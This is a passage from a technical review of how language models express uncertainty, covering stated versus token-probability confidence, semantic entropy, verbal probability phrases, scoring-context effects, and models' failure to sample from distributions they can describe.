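When asked directly in a separate call, the model gave an estimate of 2%. The unweighted average of the five estimates is 2.3%. All five come from one reply, and each follows the ones before it, so they are not independent and their errors can't be relied on to cancel.

Weights could affect the result because asking for them changes the prompt, which may change the estimates, and because applying them changes the arithmetic afterwards. Jhang separated these effects in a preregistered experiment with four prompts, the same four models and 1,280 replies. Some problems required Bayes' rule. The others stated the same facts as either success rates or failure rates, and the framing gap is the difference between a model's answers to the two versions.

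| Mean over four models, in percentage points | One direct estimate | Short written calculation | Several estimates, no weights | Several estimates with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on Bayes problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error on framing problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Framing gap | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three errors by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. When Jhang compared weighted and plain averages of the replies that contained weights, the errors differed by only 0.05 to 0.07 points. A researcher who made only this second comparison would have missed the increase in error from asking for weights.

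Compared with one direct estimate, the weighted format raised the average error on Bayes problems by 5.46 points and lowered it on framing problems by 5.76 points. The framing average improved only because Gemma 4 26B's error fell by 31.5 points; the error of the other three models rose by an average of 2.82 points. The written calculation had the lowest error of any prompt on Bayes problems and no measurable error on framing problems, so it is sensible to have the model calculate the answer when a question has a computable one. The experiment doesn't cover confidence in factual answers, where no such calculation exists.

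An earlier part of the study covered softer judgements. In one, the model was told that an event had happened and then gave its probability, so the right answer was 100%. The five-estimate format raised the error of gpt-oss-120b by 10.7 points and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 4.2 points. Since no estimate can exceed 100%, any spread among the five must pull their average below 100%. This may explain why the error of gpt-oss-120b rose, but it can't explain why Sonnet's fell.

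Models also often break the requested format. On a related set of problems, Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, gave a single line instead of five in 55 of 70 replies. When Jhang asked for one overall estimate first and then five in ascending order, the number fell to 5 of 70. This change did not reliably make the estimates more accurate. The mean error fell from 15.3 to 13.5 points on framing problems but rose from 24.8 to 25.7 on Bayes problems.

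### Words as a scale

Phrases such as "unlikely" and "very likely" also form a response scale, with fewer steps than 0–100 and no fixed distance between steps. To compare these phrases with a model's actual accuracy, a researcher must assign each one a number, and the result depends on whose interpretation of the phrases the researcher uses.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to translate 11 expressions of probability into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each. They compared the answers with averages from a review of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave almost exactly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the other expressions, the models gave higher numbers than people. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for models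 and 37 for people.

The human average for "possible" combines people who put it near zero with others who put it near 50, so a single conversion table will misrepresent one group or the other. "Likely" and "unlikely" should add up to 100 if they are exact opposites, but people's averages add up to 85 and the models' to about 96.

The higher numbers can mislead readers when a model hedges. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than a patient reading about side effects would assume, the patient will think the risk is lower than the model's estimate. Petridis and colleagues suspected that this shift was larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the average difference was only 2.1 points and the evidence for it was borderline.

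That argument relies on the assumption that a model converts numbers to words the same way it converts words to numbers. To test this, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and asked in a separate call what number the word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.1 for GPT-4o. A model that always answered 50 would miss by 25 points on average, and four models did worse, including Llama 3 8B at 27.7. Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited set of words. If those words correspond to *k* evenly spaced values, each value covers a range of 100/*k* points and the average distance to the middle of the range is 25/*k*, or 1.7 points for the 15 values that GPT-5.5 used.

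Some models reversed the scale in preliminary tests, so the prompt stated that higher numbers mean more likely. Asking for an explanation made most models' numbers steadier, but GPT-5.4 nano sometimes still reversed the scale when explaining its number for "impossible". In several replies about "certain" and "almost certain", gpt-oss-20b estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing. These numbers were valid and within range, so a parser would have accepted them.

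A model that consistently translates probability words into numbers may still use those words badly. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human values for 115 expressions, then calculated the values that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers were right. On science questions, "almost certain" had a human value of 0.92 and a fitted value of 0.68, while "very likely" had values of 0.85 and 0.36. The fitted values describe how trustworthy answers containing each phrase were, not how GPT-4o would define the phrase.

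The individual fitted values are less reliable than the broader result, because the fit used 300 questions from each dataset and many phrases are rare. "Likely" came out at exactly 0.00, which would mean that answers containing the word were never right. Three phrases share the value 0.355, probably because there was too little data to tell them apart. On GSM8K, applying human values to GPT-4o's wording gave an AUROC of 0.41, so wrong answers were slightly more likely than right ones to come with the more confident phrases. Fitted values, tested on other questions, raised the AUROC to about 0.60. Values fitted to one model also worked fairly well on others, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72 on the science questions, which suggests that models hedge in similar ways.

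## Stated confidence compared with token probability

When a model writes that it is 90% sure of an answer, a researcher with access to its computation can also look up the probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens.

### From token probabilities to a token score

The usual *token score* is the geometric mean. For an answer whose *n* tokens have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

$$c_{\text{token}}=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

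If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36 and the score is the cube root, about 0.71. If a six-token answer has each of those probabilities twice, the product drops to about 0.13, but the score, now the sixth root, is still about 0.71.

The product of an answer's token probabilities is the probability of that answer, but their geometric mean, a score that corrects for length, is not a probability. Suppose a model is evenly split between two names, each made up of a first-name token with probability 0.5 and a surname token that is then certain. Each name scores √0.5, or 0.71, so the two scores add up to 1.41. Predictable extra words also raise the score. If "Canberra" has probability 0.45 and the model then writes two more tokens that are certain, the score rises from 0.45 to 0.77. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar,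 Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that correcting for length this way has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification.

### Semantic entropy for free text

A token score also belongs to one string, while a free-text answer can take many forms. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed *semantic entropy* for this case in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The researcher samples several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second model judges. The probability *P*(*c*) of a meaning *c* is the sum over the strings in its group, rescaled so that all the groups add up to 1. Semantic entropy is then

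$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

If a model does not expose token probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace *P*(*c*). If 100 runs give Canberra 60 times, Sydney 30 times and Melbourne 10 times, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If half of the Canberra answers read "It's Canberra", the entropy over strings would be 1.31, with the extra 0.42 due only to phrasing.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model, with ten sampled answers per question. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for P(True). The version that only counts samples did about as well. The models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and P(True) improved with model size, so semantic entropy's lead over P(True) may be smaller today.

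The method can make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and reported uncertainty where there was none. Semantic entropy also gives one value per question, so Canberra and Sydney would get the same value as answers to a question about Australia's capital. A model that answers Sydney every time has an entropy of zero, even though the answer is wrong.

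### Why neither number is the model's true confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that nothing yet justifies treating a model's token probability as its real degree of belief, and its stated confidence as a more or less accurate report of that belief. A degree of belief concerns a proposition, while token probabilities concern strings, so some rule has to connect them.

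Several rules could be used to infer a model's confidence in a claim from its token probabilities. For the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", the simplest rule uses the probability of "Yes", but this ignores "yes" and "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all affirmative tokens includes these, but some probability still goes to irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle". Dividing by the total for affirmative and negative tokens, much as P(True) does, fixes that problem but leaves out "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one measure of confidence. Even a rule that did so would give a different result for the question "Is it true that Canberra is the capital?"

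Stated confidence is no better a measure of a model's belief than token probability, since even a model with a definite belief would sometimes sample a different number. Keeling and Street leave open whether models have beliefs of this kind.

A developer who only wants a number that predicts errors can ignore that question and test each number against right and wrong answers. But the argument means that a gap between stated confidence and token score isn't necessarily an error in either. The gap would be an error if stated confidence were simply a readout of token probabilities, which *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* calls a first-order account. That paper's evidence that models evaluate their answers separately counts against this account.

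### How closely the two agree in 30 models

Hefan Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026. They tested 16 base models and 14 instruction-tuned ones from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an option and stated its confidence from 0 to 10. For token probability, they used the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options added up to 1. They measured association (whether the two numbers rise and fall together), closeness (how far apart they are) and calibration (whether stated confidence matches accuracy).

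The correlation between stated confidence and token probability was weak on single questions, averaging 0.135, so one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. When the researchers first averaged both measures within each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the averages was 0.483.

Average stated confidence can match average token probability even when the two differ on individual answers. If a model states 90% on every question of an easy task and 60% on every question of a hard one, and its token probabilities have the same averages, its stated confidence still doesn't show which answers within either task are doubtful. Much of the 0.483 correlation between averages also comes from combining base and instruction-tuned models, because instruction-tuned models have higher averages on both measures. The correlation was 0.261 among base models alone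 and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models.

| Mean over settings | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on single questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the two numbers | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |
| ECE of token probability | 0.129 or 0.140, depending on the prompt | 0.286 |

The difference in correlation could be due to chance (*p* = 0.054). The difference in the ECE of stated confidence is far too large to be due to chance, so a researcher who looked only at correlation might prefer the worse calibrated models. For the instruction-tuned models, token probabilities were as badly calibrated as stated confidence.

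The correlations are weak partly because both measures vary little. The token probability of the chosen option averaged 0.875 in instruction-tuned models, and many stated confidences were near the top of the scale. Two nearly constant measures can't correlate strongly, even when they agree. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the average correlation fell from 0.340 to 0.218. In the 14-billion-parameter base models of those two generations, the standard deviation of stated confidence fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points out of 10.

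*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found the same crowding in five Qwen2.5 models, where 13,121 of 15,000 confidences on a scale of 0 to 100 were 90 or higher. The study also shows that well-calibrated confidence can still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. On 842 questions, its calibrated version of stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, against 0.068 for agreement among sampled answers. But stated confidence had only half the *resolution*, the part of the Brier score that measures this separation, so its Brier score was worse, at 0.171 against 0.147. Reporting the overall accuracy of 28% for every question would have scored 0.202.

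For free-text answers, Zhang and colleagues correlated stated confidence with semantic entropy, reversing the sign of the entropy so that higher values meant more certainty. Across ten instruction-tuned models, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions and from −0.02 to 0.25 on conversational questions about a passage. The prompts may have lowered these correlations because they included example answers with random confidence scores, so stated confidence in the examples was unrelated to the answers.

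### Remarks and example scores in the prompt

The researchers also put short remarks before the task. Some criticised the model's earlier answers, some praised them, and some were nonsense, such as a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In three models, mean stated confidence rose from 8.43 out of 10 to 8.61 after criticism, 8.65 after nonsense and 8.81 after praise. The correlation between stated confidence and token probability fell from 0.266 to 0.146 after criticism, 0.178 after nonsense and 0.130 after praise.

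Zhang and colleagues conclude that tone inflates confidence, but in their study nonsense raised confidence slightly more than criticism did. This suggests that most of the effect comes from adding any extra text, though praise may have some further effect. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer did not significantly change confidence or correlation.

The example scores in the prompt had a stronger influence on how varied the reports were. Prompts for base models contained two solved questions, each with a confidence score. When both examples had the same score, the models' scores bunched together and the correlation fell. A very high example score pushed reports towards 8 to 10. Scores that were close but different, such as 5 and 6, worked best, and the researchers used such pairs in the main experiment. They chose these pairs partly for the correlation they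 produced on three of the eight tasks used in that experiment, so the average correlation of 0.135 is probably slightly too high.

Stated confidence may be useful even when it is only weakly informative. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, the researchers sampled 16 answers per question and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes and 78.3% with votes weighted by stated confidence. The prompt for the unweighted vote didn't ask for confidence, so some of the gain could come from the change of prompt.

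### The same answer in different scoring contexts

Asking a model to state its confidence can also change its token probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues removed the request, the average token probability of the base models' chosen options rose by two to five points, but it hardly changed in instruction-tuned models. Whether a study measures token probability with or without the request could therefore affect whether token probability or stated confidence looks better. This may be one reason earlier comparisons disagree.

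Kim and Kang tested this by changing only the scoring context and keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label the same. They ran five instruction-tuned models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on four question sets, for a total of 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each. The models gave each answer and its stated confidence in a single reply to Tian and colleagues' prompt.

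| Scoring context | Text before the answer | Mean token score | ECE of token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare context | User's turn: the question, then "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| "Answer:" slot | User's turn: the question. Assistant's turn: "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| "Guess:" slot | User's turn: the request for a guess and a probability. Assistant's turn: "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

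Stated confidence was the same in both comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.702. This was 0.134 higher than the token score's AUROC in the bare context, but 0.055 lower than its AUROC in the "Guess:" slot, where the model had produced the answer. The token score's AUROC was higher in the "Guess:" slot in all 20 settings, so the new context must have changed how the answers ranked and not just raised their scores.

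The average ECE of the token score barely changed because large shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. For example, if the token score rises from 0.15 in the bare context to 0.73 in the "Guess:" slot, the error falls from 55 points to 3 for a model that is right 70% of the time, but rises from 15 points to 43 for one that is right 30% of the time. Within single settings, the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token score changed by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average size of that difference in the bare context (0.304).

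The better signal, stated confidence or token probability, changed between the bare context and the "Guess:" slot in 8 of the 20 settings under ECE. It changed in 13 under AUROC, but the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts in only 8 of those 13. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters. In base models, it was about half as large under ECE and had no consistent direction under AUROC. However, base models often did not follow the requested format, and only 12% of one model's answers were usable.

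### Which part of the prompt matters

The "Guess:" slot differs from the bare context in several ways. Kim and Kang separated these differences by combining four versions of the user's turn with two openings for the assistant's turn. The table gives the AUROC of the token score, again for the same answers.

| User's turn | Reply opens with "Answer:" | Reply opens with "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
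| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the improvement came from telling the model to answer briefly. Asking for a probability added nothing when the reply opened with "Guess:" and lowered the AUROC by 0.033 when it opened with "Answer:". How much each change contributes depends on the order in which they are made.

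A likely explanation is that a chat model asked a bare question tends to reply in a full sentence, so the single word "Canberra" gets a low probability because it is an unusual way to begin, not because Sydney is more likely. An instruction to be brief removes much of this uncertainty about style, so the probability depends more on the answer. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. Even the bare context there asked for a single letter, and the AUROC shift averaged only 0.043 and never changed which signal was better.

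Part of any reported gap between the two signals therefore comes from how they are measured. Scoring answers after a bare question puts the token score at a disadvantage, which makes stated confidence look better by comparison. When Kim and Kang started from the short-guess instruction instead, moving to the "Guess:" slot shifted the gap by only 0.113 under ECE and 0.050 under AUROC, and the intervals did not support any of the changes in which signal performed better.

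Every scoring context affects the token score, but the prompt that produced the answer is the sensible choice for a model that has to decide whether to give that answer. For a second set of answers, generated with the short-guess instruction, the token score's AUROC was 0.775 in the prompt that produced them, 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot and 0.573 in the bare context. Scores in the prompt that produced the answers are inflated, because at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token in that context. Recalibration can correct this, but only for one context at a time. A correction fitted in the bare context and applied in the "Guess:" slot, or vice versa, made the Brier score worse by 0.05 to 0.15 on average.

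### Answers supplied by the researchers

The weakness of stated confidence, as Seo and colleagues found, is that the number may hardly depend on the answer. Kim and Kang wrote an answer after "Guess:" themselves and let the model add only the probability. As a check, they first supplied the model's own answer again. Mean confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any setting, and about 97% of the individual numbers stayed the same, so supplying the answer this way has little effect on confidence by itself.

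Changing the wording of a correct answer had a larger effect. The trivia questions list several accepted forms of each answer, and models were 0.114 more confident in the standard form than in the first alternative listed. They were also much more likely to produce the standard form.

Swapping a right answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question lowered stated confidence by only 0.056. The right answer received more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%, so it ranked higher 55% of the time if ties count as half. On the trivia questions, when the right answer was given in its alternative form, the wrong answer received 0.019 more confidence. Answers taken from unrelated questions received only 0.183, so the models do react to an answer that is plainly out of place.

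The AUROC of 0.702 is compatible with this weak preference because higher confidence on easy questions is enough to produce that score, as in Xia and colleagues' simulation.

The supplied answers also provide evidence about ownership bias, because they all appeared in the assistant's turn and the prompt named no author. On questions a model had got wrong, it was 0.044 more confident in its own wrong answer than in another model's. This difference is much smaller than the effect Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when they moved an answer between turns. It may not be due to authorship at all, because a model's own wrong answer is usually the one it rates as most plausible.

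### What a comparison must disclose

Kim and Kang used their results to list what a study should report. The table gives the evidence for each item.

| What to disclose | What happened when it varied |
|---|---|
| The prompt and decoding method that produced the answer | In the "Guess:" slot, answers produced there scored 0.187 higher than answers to the same questions from the short-guess prompt |
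| Whether the scored text is the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead moved the ECE gap by 0.224 in the "Guess:" slot |
| The full text before the scored answer, including the chat template | The gap moved by 0.287 under ECE and 0.189 under AUROC |
| How the study combines token probabilities | Using only the first token moved the ECE gap by 0.054 to 0.060 |
| The rule for counting an answer as right, and the answer format | Requiring an exact match moved the ECE gap by 0.181 in the bare context and 0.005 in the "Guess:" slot |
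| The ECE estimator and its bins, with a ranking measure such as AUROC | The estimator moved the gap by 0.027 or less on average |
| Intervals for the gap | Five of the 13 changes of the better signal under AUROC did not hold up |
| The source and exact wording of any supplied answer | Another correct wording changed stated confidence by 0.114 |

Scoring the reference answer is a serious error because the score can't be computed without the right answer, which a working system doesn't have. It also raised the AUROC of the token score from 0.757 to 0.783 in the "Guess:" slot, because a model that gives the right answer a high probability has usually answered correctly.

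Studies should also report how many distinct confidence values the model used and how ties were treated. The stepwise scoring used by Merdjanovska and colleagues lowered the results for stated confidence but hardly affected those for token probabilities.

Finally, the measure should match the use. A safety filter may have to flag harmful text while raising false alarms on only 1% of harmless text, and an AUROC averaged over all cutoffs is a poor guide to performance at that limit. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested this kind of filter and also hallucination detection. At the 1% limit, stated confidence caught only 15.5% of the target cases when the model reasoned first and 10% when it didn't, while token probabilities caught more.

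Published studies don't always give these details. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 studies that compared stated confidence with a probability-based signal. The studies fully described the scoring context for 11 of the methods, of which six used a prompt that did not ask for confidence and five used one that did. They explained how they combined token probabilities for only seven of the 15. The sample was small and only one person rated it, so these counts don't show how common the omissions are. Where a study doesn't state the context, readers can't tell how much of the reported gap would remain if the prompt changed.

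## Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model can also report probabilities for a whole set of outcomes. Suppose a prompt asks for A with probability 70% and B with 30%. *Describing* this distribution means writing "A: 70%, B: 30%". *Sampling* from it means replying with one letter per run, with A in about 70 of 100 runs. A model could also predict how often it would actually reply A, but that requires knowledge of its own behaviour, while describing and sampling require only knowledge of the target.

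Social scientists who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents depend on sampling, because they treat each reply as a draw from the opinions of some group. The usual measure of how well a model does either task is the *total variation distance* between the target *P* and the distribution *Q* that the model wrote or produced:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If the target is 70/30 and the model replies A every time, the distance is (|0.7 − 1| + |0.3 − 0|)/2 = 0.3, the share of replies that would have to change from A to B. A model that repeats one answer always scores 1 minus the target probability of that answer, so it scores 0.3 here, 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.8 for an even choice among five numbers. Chance also adds a little, since 200 draws by a perfect sampler would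 be about 0.03 away from the 70/30 target on average.

### The same answer in nearly every run

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o seven target distributions and called it 200 times for each at temperature 1. For the 70/30 target, all 200 replies were A. For a target of 50%, 30% and 20%, the most probable option made up 98% of replies. Another prompt specified 1 and 5 half the time each, and never 2, 3 or 4. The model replied 1 every time, which avoided the excluded numbers but did not produce the even split. The only target it matched was "always 5".

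GPT-4o also replied A in all 200 runs when the prompt gave no probabilities, so the 70/30 result alone doesn't show that the numbers affected its replies. When Jang and colleagues swapped the target to 30% A and 70% B, all 200 replies were B. The requested probabilities therefore determined which answer the model gave, but it didn't give the two answers in the requested proportions.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found the same pattern by varying the requested probability in small steps. They asked eight models to reply "1" with probability *p* and "0" otherwise, and made 100 calls for each value of *p*. In all eight models, the rate of "1" replies jumped from near 0% to near 100% around *p* = 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, replied "1" in 2% of calls when the prompt asked for 45%. Raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum of 2 made essentially no difference. The jump also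 overrode strong preferences for particular words. Given an even choice between "sun" and "moon", Gemini chose "sun" 98% of the time, but it never chose "sun" when the prompt listed that word first and asked for it 49% of the time.

The failure persisted when five of the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. In one problem, a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. To preserve those proportions, a model should assign the fragment to A with probability 40%. All five models reached this conclusion in their written reasoning but then almost never chose A.

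A model might be treating such requests as questions about the most likely outcome. If A has a 70% chance and B a 30% chance, always answering A matches a random draw 70% of the time, while a faithful sampler matches it 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so training that rewards one best answer would favour repeating A. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models also repeat themselves when all outcomes are equally likely. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

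### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on five targets: an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, the 70/30 split and two uneven distributions over five numbers. A model that always gave a most probable answer would average 0.54 on this set.

| Prompt given to GPT-4o | Mean distance from target |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| Report of how far the model's earlier draws were from the target | 0.47 |
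| Apology for unclear instructions, then the target again | 0.48 |
| The same problem described as another assistant's | 0.50 |
| Warning about collapse to one answer | 0.52 |
| Twenty example draws in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, done silently | 0.43 |
| A written sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 draws in one reply | 0.03 |
| The probabilities themselves | 0.03 |

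The first eight prompts asked for one draw per call, and the best single result among them was 0.11, for the fair coin with silent reasoning. For the 70/30 target, the sampling algorithm told the model to pick a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and reply A if *u* was below 0.7, and B otherwise. This should have worked in principle, and GPT-4o followed the rule in every run, but its values of *u* all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always replied A. On two of the five-number targets, the reply usually didn't match the *u* the model had picked.

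Jang and colleagues classify the list of 20 as a description, and their evidence supports this. With lists of one, the error returned to at least 0.30 on all four targets tested. With lists of 20, separate calls put the values in nearly the same order (rank correlations of at least 0.96), which independent draws could not produce. For the coin, the model mostly alternated heads and tails. Yang and Zhang saw similar planning when they asked for ten decisions in one reply. When the requested probability was 15%, most models gave exactly one "1" in the great majority of replies, although a random process would do so only 35% of the time. Such lists get the proportions about right but vary too little from one list to the next.

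For the last prompt, a program made 200 draws from the probabilities that the model wrote. Correct probabilities would have scored about 0.04 on average after this sampling, so the score of 0.03 is no evidence of error in the description. But it's also not much of an achievement, since the prompt specified the target and the model mainly had to repeat it.

Newer models collapse less completely in at least some cases. Jang and colleagues ran the plain request on five more models, and the distance exceeded 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and target. The average distance was 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 0.29 for GPT-5.4. In a separate run of the 70/30 target, GPT-5.4 gave the more probable answer in 77% of calls, so the claim that models "cannot sample" is too strong for that model and target.

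### Why raising the temperature doesn't restore the split

Before the program picks a token, the model computes a score for each candidate, called a *logit*. If the logit of A exceeds that of B by *g*, then at temperature *T*

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=e^{g/T}$$

A 70/30 split needs this ratio to be 0.7/0.3, so

$$T=\frac{g}{\ln(0.7/0.3)}=\frac{g}{0.847}$$

A gap of 14 would require a temperature of about 16.5. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 in GPT-4o for this target, which would require a temperature of 17.4, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At a temperature of 2 and a gap of 14, B would still appear less than once in 1,000 runs. Stating the target widened GPT-4o's gap, which was only 6.50 without it.

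A higher limit would not solve the problem, because temperature flattens the probabilities of all tokens, including irrelevant ones. Suppose 100,000 other tokens each have a logit 50 below that of A. They almost never appear at temperature 1, but at 16.5 each has a weight of e^(−50/16.5) = 0.048 relative to A, and together they outweigh A and B by more than 3,000 to 1.

Restricting the choice to A and B would avoid this, but each target would still need its own temperature. The 50/30/20 target had a gap of 3.75 between its top two options, which requires a temperature of 7.3. The even split between 1 and 5 had a gap of 9.21, and no finite temperature works because the required ratio is 1, whose logarithm is 0. Temperature also can't change which option is more probable, so it can't correct a model that favours the wrong one.

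### The effect of instruction tuning

Base models generally sample better than their instruction-tuned versions. Jang and colleagues compared both versions of three models with seven to eight billion parameters on the five targets. Tuning raised the mean distance from the target from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. A model that always gave a most probable answer would also score 0.54. However, tuning improved Llama's result on the 70/30 split from 0.15 to 0.02.

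OLMo-2's developers released the model after each stage of training, and each later release had a larger error. The mean distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on preferred and rejected replies, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage built on the one before, so these figures don't show how much each would increase the error by itself. More training doesn't always increase the error. A version of the Qwen2.5 base model with further training on code scored 0.168, slightly better than the original.

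The base models received three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned ones did not, so the comparison mixes the effects of training and prompt format. To separate the two, Jang and colleagues kept the base-model prompt and varied how much of the weight change from instruction tuning they added. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 1.25 times the change. The tuned model's distance with the chat template had been 0.540, so about a quarter of the original gap came from the prompt format and the rest from the weights.

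### Opinion surveys

Survey questions test description better than stated targets do, because the model has to estimate the distribution itself. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked five models how groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country would answer questions about politics, values and books. They compared three ways of getting a distribution from a model. The table gives each method's mean distance from the real answers.

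| Model | Percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities of the answer letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability would have produced an error of 0.363. The written percentages did much better than this, and the token probabilities did much worse. Rescaling the letters' probabilities with a temperature, ignoring all other tokens, cut GPT-4's error to 0.273 but Llama's only to 0.469.

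Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*. The error was 9% to 44% larger for the 30 answers than for the percentages. Under Jang and colleagues' classification, though, a list written in one reply is also a kind of description. Separate calls draw from the token probabilities, so the last column is closer to what a survey simulation would produce. For GPT-4, the error in that column was more than twice the error for the percentages.

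Jang and colleagues compared separate calls with a single call on 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, each with a five-point answer scale. In the standard method, GPT-4o answered each question once as each of 100 invented people, with a given race, sex, age, education, income and party. The distance between the pooled answers and the real distribution averaged 0.46. Asking for the population's percentages in a single call reduced the distance to 0.22. Basing the invented people on the actual respondents to each question didn't reduce it, and the distance was 0.48.

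To see how much the answers varied, the researchers repeated 100 combinations of invented person and question 50 times each. In 57 of them, the model gave the same answer every time. This consistency isn't necessarily wrong, because a real person might also answer consistently, and a population's variety could come from differences between people. But six demographic facts don't determine anyone's opinions, and the large error in the pooled answers shows that the invented people didn't differ from one another in the right way.

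For researchers who need an answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues randomised the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal details. This cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36. Sensitivity to wording is useful here because it supplies some of the missing variation. Any added spread would bring a collapsed distribution closer to most targets, so the lower error alone is weak evidence that the new variation was realistic. But the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans also matched the real gaps better, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, which is some evidence that it was. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases had almost no effect.

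More recent models still produce too little variety. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in economic games and personality surveys. The leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, reproduced 93%. Many of the tasks require a prediction about one person from partial information, and good predictions vary less than the outcomes, so some of this shortfall is not a sampling failure. If the information explains 36% of the variance, the best average guesses have only √0.36 = 60% of the outcomes' standard deviation.

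### Is describing simply the easier task?

One objection to all these comparisons is that describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it. A model can describe one in a single call by copying "70%" from the prompt, which takes no randomness. To sample correctly, it has to produce the right frequencies over hundreds of calls, each without access to the outputs of the others.

Jang and colleagues accept that describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it for current instruction-tuned models. They say that this is their point, since survey simulations rely on sampling when describing would be more accurate. They also note that sampling doesn't require the model to create randomness, because the program that picks tokens supplies it. The model only has to give A and B the right probabilities.

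This second argument answers more of the objection. A model can assign 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B even when it replies with one token, and the base versions of Mistral and Qwen2.5 came within 0.03 and 0.08 of doing so. The difficulty seems to come largely from training, not from the task. But the argument doesn't support the claim that the synthetic tests reveal surviving knowledge of a distribution, because the model could get most of the answer from the prompt.

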